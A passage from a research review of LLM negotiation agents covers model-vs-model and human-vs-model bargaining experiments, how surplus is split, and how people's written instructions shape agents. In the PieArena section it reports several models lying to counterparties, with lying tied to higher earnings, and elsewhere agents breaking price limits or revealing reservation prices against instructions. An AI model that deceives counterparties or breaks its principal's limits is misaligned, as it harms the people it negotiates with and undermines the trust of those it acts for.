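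On this reading, the point where the advantage shifts measures how much a model habitually charges above cost. A rational seller with a fixed guess about its customers would also have such a point, so the shift alone doesn't show that the model is biased. The shift also affects who benefits from these agents, since a buyer with a high limit does well as long as its agent keeps that limit secret.

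### What a high deal rate can hide

Researchers often score negotiators by how many games end in a deal. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, argue that this measure misses most of what matters to a principal. They tested 13 agents, each in the same 1,800 price negotiations. The leading models closed nearly every possible deal but differed in how much of the surplus they won, how well they read the counterparty and how reliably they followed the rules.

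Zhang and colleagues calculate the average share of the surplus by multiplying the deal rate by the share won in completed deals. An agent that closes 95% of possible deals and wins 60% of the surplus in each earns 57% overall. Another with the same deal rate that wins 30% each time earns 28.5%. The two would tie in a ranking by deal rate, although the first agent's principal makes twice as much. Some of the 1,800 negotiations had no zone of possible agreement, and an agent that accepts every offer would fail all of these.

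In the TERMS-Bench test, agents negotiate with a programmed simulator rather than another language model. When two language models negotiate, a good result may reflect a skilled agent or a weak opponent. The simulator follows known rules and has a hidden limit, a degree of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. In some versions its messages hint at its true stance, while in others they give little useful information.

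Because the researchers control the simulator, they can also find out where an agent goes wrong. They let it play normally, then give it the best possible estimate of the counterparty's hidden traits, and finally tell it the traits themselves. If the estimate helps a lot, the agent was bad at inferring the traits from offers and messages. If the agent still falls short of the best possible play when it knows the traits, it uses the information poorly, which is the weakness Cosentino and colleagues found.

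"Best possible" here means best against this simulator, and a person might respond differently to the same offers. The rules also require each new offer to be at least as favourable to the other side as the last, so TERMS-Bench can't detect agents that would make the mistake of taking back a concession in a free conversation.

### Bargaining styles

Ríos and colleagues compared their six models by having each play 120 sales as seller and 120 as buyer, 20 against every model including itself. The buyer's and seller's values were 60 and 40 throughout. If all the models had learned the same rational strategy, their average payoffs would have been close together. Instead:

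- Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles.
- Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the second-best seller but did clearly worse as a buyer.
- GPT-4.1 mini earned little in either role, even though it scores close to GPT-4.1 on general tests of ability.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also won the largest amounts as proposer in the ultimatum game and as first player in the resource game. As proposer, it earned 83.35 on average against GPT-4.1 mini. Ríos and colleagues see a risk that people with weaker agents will regularly lose to people with stronger ones. The sale results support this most clearly, because every model faced the same opponents with the same values.

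A much larger comparison comes from Yale University. On 5 December 2026, Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reported that the university had highlighted research on which of five leading models comes out ahead, but did not name the models. The description matches *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in April. Each of the five models bargained as buyer and as seller against every model, including itself. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 products from Craigslist and Amazon, 400 with a zone of possible agreement and 200 without.

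The seller posted a price, the buyer responded, and the two negotiated for up to ten rounds. The agents made and accepted offers through separate commands, which kept prices mentioned in conversation distinct from binding offers. They could also look up the product's past high and low prices. The table below shows the results for the 400 cases where a deal could benefit both sides. Its last two columns count a failed negotiation as zero.

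| Model | Buyer's share of surplus | Seller's share of surplus | Buyer's share, with failures | Seller's share, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 21.0% | 54.7% |

OpenAI's o3 won in both roles. As a seller, it opened at 3.04 times its reservation price on average, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. For a bicycle listed on Craigslist at $200, the experiment's formula gives the seller a reservation price between $60 and $90 and the buyer one of at most $210. With a reservation price of $75, o3 would typically ask for $228, which is more than the buyer could pay, while the other models would ask for $148 to $161.

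o3 then lowered its price quickly, giving up an average of 55% of its remaining margin in each round, which would take the bicycle from $228 to $144 and then to $106. Bergemann and colleagues see this selling strategy as a way of charging each customer the most that customer will pay, since a seller that starts high and comes down in steps finds out what price each buyer will accept. As a buyer, o3 conceded more slowly than any other model. It took 88.4% of the surplus against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 67.7% against a copy of itself.

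A seller could also win without a very high opening offer. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened at about twice its limit, like the weaker sellers, but conceded more slowly than any of them and took 72.6%. The drawback of conceding slowly was that it closed the fewest deals of any seller (91.7%). The experiment cannot establish how much of o3's success came from its opening, because it included only five models, and they differ in many other ways.

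The agents' instructions also advised them to open aggressively, make smaller and smaller concessions, and leave when necessary, so the high openings are not habits that the models developed by themselves. The experiment shows how differently five models carry out the same advice.

Among people, ambitious openings bring better prices but fewer deals. o3 got better prices with ambitious openings and still completed 95.6% of its possible sales. The rules probably helped, because a buyer that walked away earned nothing and continuing for another round carried no penalty, so even an absurd first price gave it no reason to leave. On eBay, by contrast, an annoyed buyer can turn to the next listing.

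Gemini 2.5 Flash was at the other extreme. As a buyer it conceded 67% of its remaining margin per round and finished soonest. It got the smallest share and also reached a deal least often, 86.4% of the time, so conceding quickly did not win it more deals. It looks like the overly agreeable agent that some researchers expect post-training to produce. Other experiments also suggest that agents can be too agreeable. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) cites a study by Kirshner and colleagues in which agents in supply chains bargained much like people but were more inclined to agree, and a finding from NegotiationArena that tactics such as pretending to be desperate can raise an agent's payoff by 20%.

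But Flash was an ordinary seller, taking 57.6% of the surplus and closing 94.9% of possible deals. If post-training had made it agreeable toward everyone, it should have conceded too easily in both roles. Either the model has learned something specific about how buyers behave, or it finds responding to a seller's asking price harder than setting one.

Sellers took most of the surplus in nearly every pairing, so the structure of the game explains part of the pattern. It cannot explain all of it, because the split varied between models under identical rules. The seller got 51.5% of the surplus when DeepSeek-V3 played itself and about two thirds when o3 did.

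Weaker agents also kept to their price limits less reliably against strong opponents. In the 200 cases where no price fell within both sides' limits, o3 as a buyer got GPT-4.1 to sell below its limit 11.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5%. This never happened when o3 faced itself. The instructions explicitly prohibited such sales and required agents to check each price before accepting it. A written limit is evidently a weaker safeguard when the counterparty is a skilled negotiator.

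Other 2026 studies with different designs also found differences between models. In the supply-contract games, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that more capable models realised more of the available surplus and were better at avoiding loss-making contracts. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), where agents traded books on behalf of employees, reruns of the market showed that the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the agents' instructions did.

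The evidence for specific habits is older. Takenami and colleagues used models released in 2024 and early 2025, and the five models in the Yale experiment all date from 2025. Ríos and colleagues tested six models, released between May 2024 (GPT-4o) and September 2025 (Claude 4.5 Sonnet). The strong influence of opening offers is the only habit described here that a 2026 study, by Cosentino and colleagues, has found again. The evidence for the preference for round opening prices, and for the widths at which the advantage changes sides, still comes from two models from 2025.

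## Laboratory games with people: models compared with humans, and humans facing models

Games between models reveal habits, but to learn whether people share those habits, researchers need people to play the same game for real stakes. Several research groups have made that comparison. Others have had people negotiate with an agent, where the person's attitude to machines can also affect the price.

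### Trading coloured chips

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, devised a new trading game so that the models could not repeat published results. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everybody. For every other colour, each player has a private value, drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00. Players take turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two privately accept or refuse. If both accept, one of them is chosen at random to trade. Players cannot send messages, and the game ends after nine proposals.

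Suppose the player proposing a trade values blue chips at $0.20 each, the other player values them at $0.90, and both value green chips at $0.50. If the proposer gives five blue chips for five green ones, the proposer gains $1.50 and the other player gains $2.00. If the proposer gives eight blue chips for five green ones, the proposer gains only $0.90 and the other player gains $4.70. The second trade is worse for the proposer, but it raises the total gain from $3.50 to $5.60 because more blue chips go to the player who values them more.

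Qian and colleagues recruited 216 people in the United States, who played in groups of three with two, three or four colours and kept what they gained. Groups of GPT-4o, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro and groups of Bayesian agents then played from the same starting positions. People, models and Bayesian agents never played each other. Each Bayesian agent was a program written for this game that kept a list of the values the other players might have, removed those that conflicted with what the players accepted or refused, and made the proposal with the highest expected gain.

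The table gives the results for three colours. "Possible surplus" is the most a group could have gained if everyone had known all the values and nobody had ended up worse off.

| Players | Share of possible surplus | Proposer's average gain, accepted offers | Proposer's average gain had refused offers succeeded | Chips given per chip received, accepted offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | $1.83 | 1.04 |
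| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | $0.35 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | $0.53 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | $3.39 | 0.94 |

People and GPT-4o gained nearly the same total in different ways. People typically offered one chip for one chip, which looks fair even though the chips differ in value, and their offers were refused more often than GPT-4o's. GPT-4o gave almost 1.8 chips for each one it received and kept about a third as much from an accepted offer as people did. Groups of GPT-4o players could still do well because giving more chips can enlarge the total, and because each player also received generous offers from the others. Qian and colleagues warn that an agent that gave this much to less generous players would not get it back, but they had no mixed groups to test this.

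The Bayesian agents asked for far more and were often refused, but still gained the most. They assume that other players will accept any profitable trade. Other Bayesian agents do, but some people turn down one-sided offers, so the Bayesian agents might do worse against human players.

GPT-4o's generosity looks more like the excessive agreeableness that some researchers attribute to post-training than like the average person's behaviour, but poor arithmetic could explain part of it. Both models proposed trades at a loss more often than people did, even though their instructions told them never to. People's screens calculated what a planned offer would be worth to them, while the models' instructions for proposing listed only their chips, their values and the earlier moves. GPT-4o also tended to trade too early, giving away chips that it would have needed for a better deal later.

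Two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, proposed swapping one chip for one other chip in about 90% of their offers. Judged by the ratio alone, they were as fair as people, but such small swaps left most of the possible surplus unused.

### When bargainers concede

The chip game records what players offer but shows little about how they make concessions in a long negotiation. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLM Rationalis?* using the sale of a house. The asking price is $240,000, the seller will accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer will pay no more than $235,000. The human data come from *Language of Bargaining* (Heddaya, Dworkin and colleagues, 2023), in which people haggled once by talking and once by typing only numbers. Shah and colleagues had each of four small OpenAI models negotiate the sale against itself 100 times, with written messages in place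 of speech.

They fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

offer in round x = d + b × tanh(ax − c)

Here d is the centre of the curve, b is half the distance that the offers travel, a is the pace of the concessions and c shifts them earlier or later. From this they calculated two measures. Burstiness is the pace multiplied by the distance, after rescaling both to lie between 0 and 1, so it is high when a bargainer makes a big concession quickly. Rigidity is the share of the haggle that lies outside the fast part of the curve. The fast part, between the two points where the curve bends most sharply, lasts 1.32/|a| rounds. In a haggle of T rounds,

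rigidity = 1 − 1.32 / (|a| × T)

With six rounds and a = 0.6, the fast part lasts 2.2 rounds and rigidity is 0.63. The bargainer holds firm, gives way quickly and holds firm again. With a = 0.25, the fast part lasts 5.3 rounds and rigidity is only 0.12, which means steady movement throughout. These are the median results for sales with conversation:

| Bargainers | Final price | Centre of buyer's offers | Buyer's burstiness | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity |
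|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,500 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $225,000 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $225,000 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.58 |

People split the surplus equally and conceded in bursts. The model buyers kept their offers near the lowest price the seller would accept, and two of the four models usually bought the house at that price. As sellers, the models were about as bursty as people (0.47 to 0.51, against 0.51 for people), so their timing differed from people's mostly when they were buying.

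The table does not show where people started, because d is the centre of the whole curve. A buyer who opens at $225,000 and climbs to $235,000 also has a centre of $230,000. Shah and colleagues call d the "anchor" and treat it as the opening position, so the table does not support their conclusion that people open near the middle of the range.

The low rigidity of the model buyers is also hard to interpret, because the formula leaves out b, the size of the concessions. A buyer who never moves from $225,000 makes no concessions whose pace could be measured, so the fitted pace means very little. Shah and colleagues interpret GPT-4.1-mini's rigidity of 0.01 as over-compliance, yet its buyers typically paid $225,000, the best price they could get. The formula also depends on the number of rounds, which the sources report differently. Shah and colleagues count about five rounds in the human haggles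 by number, while Heddaya and colleagues report averages of 17.9 new offers and 11.3 repeated ones.

The price of $225,000, which is exactly the seller's floor, has simpler explanations. Sellers run by three of the models often revealed their reservation price early, against their instructions. The buyers may also have been following their own instructions, since the buyer prompts printed in the paper set a target of $225,000, although those prompts come from a later part of the study.

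In that later part, Shah and colleagues varied how urgently each side needed a deal and how good its alternatives were. The models hardly responded. Given a description of the house and of recent local sales, GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000 whether the seller's position was strong or weak, and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 in all six situations. An agent that ignores its own bargaining strength serves the person it represents badly. No people played these versions, so we don't know whether they would have adapted better.

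### Students of negotiation against GPT-5

Shah and colleagues also conclude that better models do not negotiate better, but they tested only small ones. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on exercises from negotiation courses at an American business school, and also tested the students who had taken the courses.

In one integrative exercise, a recruiter and a candidate settle several terms of a job offer. The 23 pairs of students averaged 87.4% of the largest possible surplus. Pairs of GPT-5 averaged 96.0%, but pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 averaged only 80.0% and pairs of Gemini 2.5 Flash 75.4%. Zhu, Cui and colleagues then added software that made each agent track the other side's preferences and plan every round. Opus rose to 90.3%, and no model still did significantly worse than the students. Some of the weakness in integrative bargaining therefore comes from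 how people set up an agent rather than from the model itself.

Students also bargained directly with GPT-5. When they sold a property to it, with price as the only issue, GPT-5 took an average of 60.3% of the surplus over 68 sessions. However, the students were always the sellers, and no two students played this exercise against each other, so the scenario itself may favour buyers. In 40 sessions of a hiring exercise with several issues and randomly assigned roles, the students took 53.8%. This was not statistically different from an equal split, even though the students had just received coaching for this kind of negotiation.

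The study also suggests that arithmetic errors may have affected play in the chip game. In games between models, GPT-4.1's calculations were accurate only 5.4% of the time, compared with 99.6% for GPT-5. If GPT-4o, which is older than both, calculated as badly as GPT-4.1, some of its apparent generosity probably came from miscalculation.

Better bargainers were not more honest. A language model judged the transcripts without knowing who had written them, and it put the rate of lying at 33.9% for GPT-5.2, 39.9% for Gemini 3 Pro and 11.3% for Grok 4. Models lied more when price was the only issue, with Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rising from 23.3% to 50.4%. In such negotiations, much of the persuasion rests on claims about costs or rival offers that the other side cannot check. Lying was also associated with slightly larger shares of the surplus, so a principal who selects agents by their earnings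 may end up favoring dishonest ones.

### Supply contracts

*Talking terms*, by Kirshner, Pan and Wu, compares models with the people in an experiment that Davis and Hyndman published in 2021. In the game, a supplier and a retailer negotiate a wholesale price and an order quantity without knowing how many customers will come. According to *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behaviour* (2026), a summary written with the researchers, the models played in eight groups of three suppliers and three retailers, and prices and costs changed from one negotiation to the next.

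The agents bargained much like people, using simple rules of thumb, but they agreed more readily. This made the supply chain as a whole more efficient and may have made the division of the surplus less equal. Accepting unequal offers can have both effects. If a contract gives one side $80 and the other $20, a person who refuses it as unfair destroys the $100 surplus, while an agent that accepts it preserves the surplus but leaves it unequally divided. Kirshner and colleagues suggest that the models treat any agreement as better than none, perhaps as a result of post-training.

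Agents that readily agree can also be easier to exploit. When Kirshner and colleagues led the agents to believe that the supplier's costs were higher than they were, suppliers did better, but retailers did worse and total efficiency fell.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, nine newer models reached agreement in 98.9% of 9,840 supply negotiations. Such frequent agreement does not prove that the models were too agreeable. The goods cost 30 to make and sold for 60, so there was normally a deal that benefited both sides, and walking away would usually have been a mistake.

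### People opposite an agent

In the experiments described so far, people mostly bargained with people and models with models. People may bargain differently when they know the counterparty is a machine. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) tested this in a preregistered study of 78 students at the University of Osaka, *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*

The students played ten rounds of a three-stage alternating-offers game over 100 points, with new partners and roles each round. At each new stage, the first player's points lost 40% of their value and the second player's lost 60%. Two selfish and perfectly rational players would settle at once, and the second player would get 16 points.

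There were three conditions, each with 26 students. In the first, students played each other. In the second, they played GPT-5.4 and knew that its points would go to nobody. In the third, they also played GPT-5.4, but its earnings could go to a person. After the game, there was a 50% chance that a student would be paid for the points of an AI agent that had played the same role against somebody else, rather than for their own. A student who refused an AI's offer might therefore be taking money from another student. The instructions did not explain this and said only that a participant's own pay might depend on what an AI earned.

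| Counterparty | Average opening offer by students | Equal splits among 130 opening offers | Opening offers below 50 that students accepted | Games without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another student | 41.7 | 27 | 85.3% | 8.5% |
| AI | 38.2 | 9 | 86.0% | 1.9% |
| AI whose earnings may go to a student | 38.3 | 11 | 97.6% | 0% |

Students offered the AI less than they offered each other, perhaps because they cared less about a machine or expected it to settle for less. Average offers did not recover under a rule that a student might receive the money, which suggests that concern for the recipient was not the whole reason. Fu and colleagues suggest that the first player's strong position outweighed such concern. The link to another student may also have been too indirect to affect the offers, since many participants reported that the rule hardly influenced them.

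More surprisingly, students refused low offers from a machine about as often as low offers from each other, although the machine had no use for the points and could not feel punished. Some people evidently refuse an unfair share even when only they lose by it. They almost stopped refusing when a refusal might hurt another student. Their own expected loss from refusing was half as large in that condition, which should have made refusing more attractive, so concern for the other student is a plausible explanation.

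The evidence for it is weaker than the percentages suggest. Students refused 18 opening offers from the AI in the second condition and three in the third. Only 26 people in each condition made these decisions, several times each, so a few stubborn people could account for much of the difference. The main significance test nevertheless treated every decision as independent.

GPT-5.4's own behaviour is at least as informative about inherited patterns. It opened with an offer of exactly 40 points in 253 of 260 games. That is two and a half times what a selfish player would offer another selfish player, and it equals the average human offer in the pooled ultimatum experiments. Since people sometimes refuse low offers, 40 may have been a sensible choice. Its refusals when students made the first offer are harder to defend. It refused 41 times, and in 40 of them its own counteroffer would have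 earned it less than the offer it refused. A typical counteroffer would have left it with 42 points, which the delay reduced to about 17.

People do this too, and in people it looks like punishment for unfairness. The AI had no reputation to protect, because it remembered nothing from earlier rounds. It may have been imitating people, since the alternating-offers game is famous enough for the training text to contain the human results. If so, the habit would have cost a principal money. The AI may also have overlooked how much its points shrank with delay.

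Students who moved first earned 56.3 points on average against the AI and 51.4 against each other, partly because deals between students failed more often. But the AI opened at 40 every time and usually accepted a little less than 40, so its behavior was easy to learn, and in all three conditions students lowered their offers as the rounds went on.

A principal can change how people respond by changing the agent's manner. *Brave new procurement deals* reports three experiments in which business students and professional negotiators played suppliers facing a buyer based on ChatGPT. Competitive instructions got the chatbot larger discounts and better payment terms in less time, while collaborative instructions left suppliers more trusting, more satisfied and keener to deal with it again. Earlier research on hard and soft bargaining found much the same trade-off when people bargained with each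 other.

### Adviser, coach or delegate

A principal can hand over only part of a negotiation. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play the coloured-chip game three times, each time with a different kind of help from the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. As an adviser, the model recommended a move, which the player could change or ignore. As a coach, it commented on a move the player had drafted. As a delegate, it made the move itself, and the player could not stop it. All three members of a group were offered the same kind of help, and each could decline it on any turn.

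This model was one of those that had mostly swapped single chips in the earlier study. With more elaborate instructions, groups made up only of this agent gained 59.5% of the possible surplus, compared with 53.7% for human groups. The single-chip swaps therefore did not reflect a fixed limit on the model's ability.

When asked which help they would choose for another game, 44% of the players picked the adviser, 19% the delegate, 15% the coach and 21% none. Many who liked the adviser said it left them in control. Groups with access to the delegate earned the most, 8.4 percentage points more of the possible surplus than human groups without help. The gain was 2.6 points with the coach and 0.6 with the adviser. Only the delegate's gain was statistically significant (p = 0.033), and it was not significant after correcting for three comparisons (p = 0.10). The groups without help also came from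 the earlier experiment, so players were not randomly assigned to play with or without help.

Zhu, Thain and colleagues attribute the delegate's lead to a "human filter", meaning that players spoil good suggestions, and some of their data fit this. Players changed 29% of the offers they requested from the adviser, more often making them smaller than larger. After hearing from the coach, they changed only about 30% of their draft offers and kept 96% of their decisions to accept or refuse.

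But the filter cannot explain most of the difference between the adviser and the delegate. Accepted offers made with the adviser's help were about as numerous as the delegate's accepted offers and created nearly as much surplus on average ($3.20, compared with $3.29). The gap was in offers players made without help, which created $2.68 in games with the adviser and $3.11 in games with the delegate. Time pressure may have contributed. Players had 60 seconds for each proposal, and the model took more than ten seconds to answer, which left less time to think about the adviser's suggestion or revise a draft for the coach.

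The delegate did not appear to enrich its users at the expense of others. In games where it was available, players who never used it for an offer earned about a fifth more than players in the human groups, and slightly more than those who did use it. Zhu, Thain and colleagues suggest that the delegate's better offers improved trading for everyone. But the non-users' higher earnings also lost significance after correction (p = 0.16), and these players had chosen not to use the delegate, perhaps because they were good at the game. If better offers helped everyone, the adviser should have had the same effect, since its users made about as many successful offers of similar quality. Yet players who went without help in the adviser games earned no more than those in the human groups.

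## Experiments in which people write the agent's instructions

Researchers wrote the instructions for the delegate in the coloured-chip game. Someone who sends an agent to sell a car usually has to tell it how to bargain, and may do so badly. Two large experiments had people write the instructions, one for a used-car sale and the other for an international competition. Within each experiment, all the agents ran on the same model, so any lasting differences between them had to come from the instructions.

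### One car, one model, many authors

In the experiment by Imas and colleagues, each participant wrote one set of instructions for an agent selling a 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles and no accidents, and another for an agent buying it. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. The researchers asked for a "strategic playbook" that would still work if the numbers changed, and gave examples of good and bad ones. Participants could run as many trial negotiations as they liked before submitting.

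The submitted agents then negotiated with other participants' agents. Each participant's bonus was the average surplus that their two agents won, divided by 1,000, with a failed negotiation counted as zero surplus. A participant whose agents always settled at $20,000 won $2,000 in each role and received $2. A participant whose agents always bought at $19,000 and sold at $21,000 received $3.

This payment rule gave everyone the same goal. In a real sale, one owner may accept a low price because they need the cash this week, and another because they dislike haggling. Imas and colleagues argue that such preferences should not affect the results here, and that differences in surplus therefore reflect how well people instructed their agents. This is mostly convincing, but people who felt uneasy about writing ruthless instructions could write gentler ones and lose only a dollar or so, so their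 preferences could still have affected the results.

Each agent also met many counterparties. If an agent beats the average against nearly everybody, the likely cause is its instructions, whereas a single sale at $21,000 may only mean that the buyer was weak. In a separate part of the experiment, people haggled with each other over the same car in real time, each as buyer or seller, and Imas and colleagues again paid them according to their surplus.

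### How much the author matters

Imas and colleagues found no sign that deals become more alike when everyone hands their bargaining to the same model. Outcomes varied as much between agents as between people, and possibly more. The identity of the person who wrote an agent's instructions mattered as much as the information or software that the agents shared, and often more.

One possible reason is that people correct themselves during a conversation. A seller who asks for far too much notices the buyer's irritation and comes down. An agent told never to go below $21,500 may follow that rule against every buyer, including those who would have paid $21,000. The comparison of the two spreads is rough, though, because people in the live haggles had one partner each, so their results depended on their partner's skill as well as their own. The researchers could average each agent's results over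 many counterparties.

Outcomes clustered at two points, zero and an equal split of the surplus. Failed negotiations count as zero, which accounts for at least some of the outcomes there. The equal split falls at $20,000, so that cluster could again reflect either a fairness norm or a preference for round numbers. That price is also the middle of the guide-book range in the description of the car.

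Imas and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in results they could predict. The personal characteristics of the people who wrote the instructions accounted for about 16.9% of it. The text of the instructions accounted for 63%, after software had converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style. These percentages correspond to correlations of about 0.41 and 0.79 between predicted and actual results.

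The text should predict more, because the agent reads it and never sees the characteristics. Two equally outgoing people of the same age can write very different playbooks. The gap between the two percentages is harder to interpret. An embedding usually contains hundreds of numbers, so a statistical model can fit some of the results by luck, unless researchers test it on instructions that weren't used to fit it.

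Better models made "not much of a difference", according to the researchers' slides. A more capable model does not necessarily make up for poor instructions, since it may carry out a bad plan more faithfully. The Decoder's article *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that instructions barely mattered in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a market among the company's employees. However, Claude interviewed the participants and their answers went into custom prompts, which may have evened out differences in how well people write.

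### How an unstated trait reaches the price

The principals' gender and personality were substantial predictors of the results, even though the agents had no information about either. In the car market, people's traits could affect the price only through the instructions they wrote. Experiments that tell an agent its principal's gender or race test the model's stereotypes instead.

Suppose a cautious seller writes "aim for about $20,000 and try not to lose the buyer", and a bolder one writes "open at $23,500 and let them walk if they stall". Neither instruction mentions caution or boldness. The first agent has a lower target and a reason to give way when the buyer hesitates, and the nervous tone of its instructions may make its messages nervous too. The buyer's agent responds by holding out. The first seller's caution ends up costing perhaps $1,000, even though neither agent has any information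 about the seller.

Research on people supports the first step, that writing carries traces of the writer. HRD's *Why people prefer negotiating with women, according to research* describes five studies led by Charlotte Townsend of Cornell University, published in June 2026 and covering more than 2,000 negotiations. In one study, people negotiated entirely through text, without names or photos. PsyPost's *People prefer negotiating with women over men, study suggests* reports that readers' ratings of a transcript depended on the writer's actual gender, regardless of the gender on its label. If human readers respond to such traces without knowing it, a language model probably responds to them too.

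Some effects of gender and personality in the car market were the opposite of those in live haggling. This counts against the simplest version of the imitation account, in which an agent copies its author. Writing instructions takes different abilities from haggling. A forceful person may win a live exchange by interrupting, staring and raising their voice, which they can't do in a prompt. A patient person gains little in a fast conversation from having thought through ten possible replies in advance, but can put all ten into the agent's instructions.

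Gender and personality can also correlate with experience with chatbots or willingness to spend another half hour on test runs, and these may be the cause instead. The experiment did not assign personalities, so it cannot separate these explanations.

### Machine fluency

Imas and colleagues use the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an agent so that it serves one's own aim. They found that people differ considerably in this ability and that personal characteristics predict it. A good negotiator may lack it. For example, an experienced car dealer can tell when a buyer is bluffing but may never have put into words how, and the agent has only the written instructions to work from.

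This matters for fairness because of the payment rule. If every negotiation ends in a sale between the two limits, the average agent wins $2,000, half of the $4,000 surplus, so an author who averages $3,000 has taken the extra $1,000 from others. Machine fluency adds to the total only when it saves a deal that would otherwise have failed. If fluent people are mostly those who already do well in markets, delegation will widen existing gaps. The reversals suggest it could also narrow some.

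These differences may not last. The experiment may have partly measured effort, because the bonus was small and testing was optional. Companies could also offer customers well-tested instructions with blanks for the price and the deadline, which should shrink the gap between skilled and unskilled writers. Zhu, Thain and colleagues point out that such experiments also leave out how much control people keep once the agent is at work. Someone who can see the messages and step in might stop a bad sale that their instructions would have allowed.

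### An international competition

The second experiment had more negotiations, and more kinds of them, than the first. It was a contest that Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues organised, with entrants from over 40 countries (MIT Sloan, *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator*, 2026). It took place in February 2025 (Walsh, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*).

In total 278 people took part, 254 in a preliminary round and 197 in the final. Almost a third reported considerable or extensive negotiating experience, and 58% were men and 22% women (the rest gave another answer or none), so they were not typical consumers. They practised on the sale of a used lamp. In the preliminary round their agents haggled over a used table. The final had three exercises: the price of a chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. The two contracts called for integrative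 bargaining.

Each entrant submitted a single set of instructions that had to work in any role. Every agent negotiated with every other agent twice in each exercise, with the roles reversed the second time. There were 64,262 negotiations in the preliminary round and 115,836 in the final, or about 180,000 altogether. The first version of the research reported about 120,000.

All agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model from 2024. The organisers opened every agent's instructions with the line "Pretend that you have never learned anything about negotiation", then told the agent to base all its behaviour on the entrant's advice. In trials, this made agents follow the entrants' texts more closely. It also makes the competition good evidence of how far instructions can change the model's behaviour, but poor evidence of what the model does by default.

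The instructions people wrote strongly affected how their agents bargained. In the table sale, average winnings ranged from $3.46 for the worst agent to $61.29 for the best. Agents completed 75% of the table sales, 68% of the chair sales, 69% of the employment contracts and 63% of the rental contracts. Many more negotiations failed than in the experiments where researchers wrote the instructions, in which agents agreed almost every time. The failures were usually avoidable, since everyone bargained over the same table and the most successful agent sold or bought it 96% of the time. Ordinary people's instructions could overcome any tendency to agree that the model had after post-training, often leaving those people worse off.

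The author had little influence on any single negotiation, however. Agents' average winnings from the table had a standard deviation of about $8, compared with about $59 for winnings in single negotiations. The square of that ratio, about 2%, is the author's share of the variation between single negotiations. The rest comes from the role, the counterparty and chance. A company buying ten thousand tables would notice the difference between a good playbook and an average one, but a person selling one table hardly would. Percentages from different experiments, such as the 63% in the car market, are therefore comparable only if they all describe single deals or all describe averages over many.

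### Why warm agents earned more overall and less per deal

The organisers asked another model, GPT-4.5, to score every entrant's text from 0 to 100 on warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs, and on dominance, meaning assertiveness in pursuing one's own. An agent can have both. MIT Sloan describes an agent called Therapist 2.0, which was told to build rapport above all else and then use everything it learned to get the most out of the deal, and which did well on almost every measure. Another agent, The Art of the Deal, was told to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, and it did badly because its counterparties kept walking away.

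Across all the agents, warmth was associated with higher winnings in every exercise, but with lower winnings when only completed deals were counted. Both can be true if warm agents close more deals. In an invented example, two agents each negotiate with the same 100 counterparties. The cold agent closes 50 deals and gains $50 in each, for a total of $2,500. The warm agent closes 80 deals and gains an average of $42.50, for a total of $3,400.

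The competition's actual results have the same shape. This table gives the change in an agent's own winnings that went with 50 extra points of warmth, at the same level of dominance:

| Exercise | All negotiations | Completed deals only |
|---|---|---|
| Table | +$6 | −$6 |
| Chair | +$3 | −$1 (not significant) |
| Employment contract | +112 points | −33 points |
| Rental contract | +226 points | −90 points |

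The competition's results could arise because warm agents concede more, because they also close deals with tough counterparties that cold agents lose, or both. In the invented example, suppose that 50 of the counterparties are easygoing and yield $50 to any agent, while the other 50 are tough and yield only $30. The cold agent closes with all the easygoing counterparties and none of the tough ones, so it averages $50 per deal. The warm agent closes with the same 50 and with 30 of the tough ones, so it averages $42.50, even though it concedes no more than the cold agent would to any counterparty.

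The finding that warm human buyers paid more for a sugar bowl is consistent with the right-hand column, since that finding concerned price. The competition also took into account what negotiators lose when they fail to reach a deal. Walsh reports Curhan's caveat that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side will keep negotiating however badly the other treats it.

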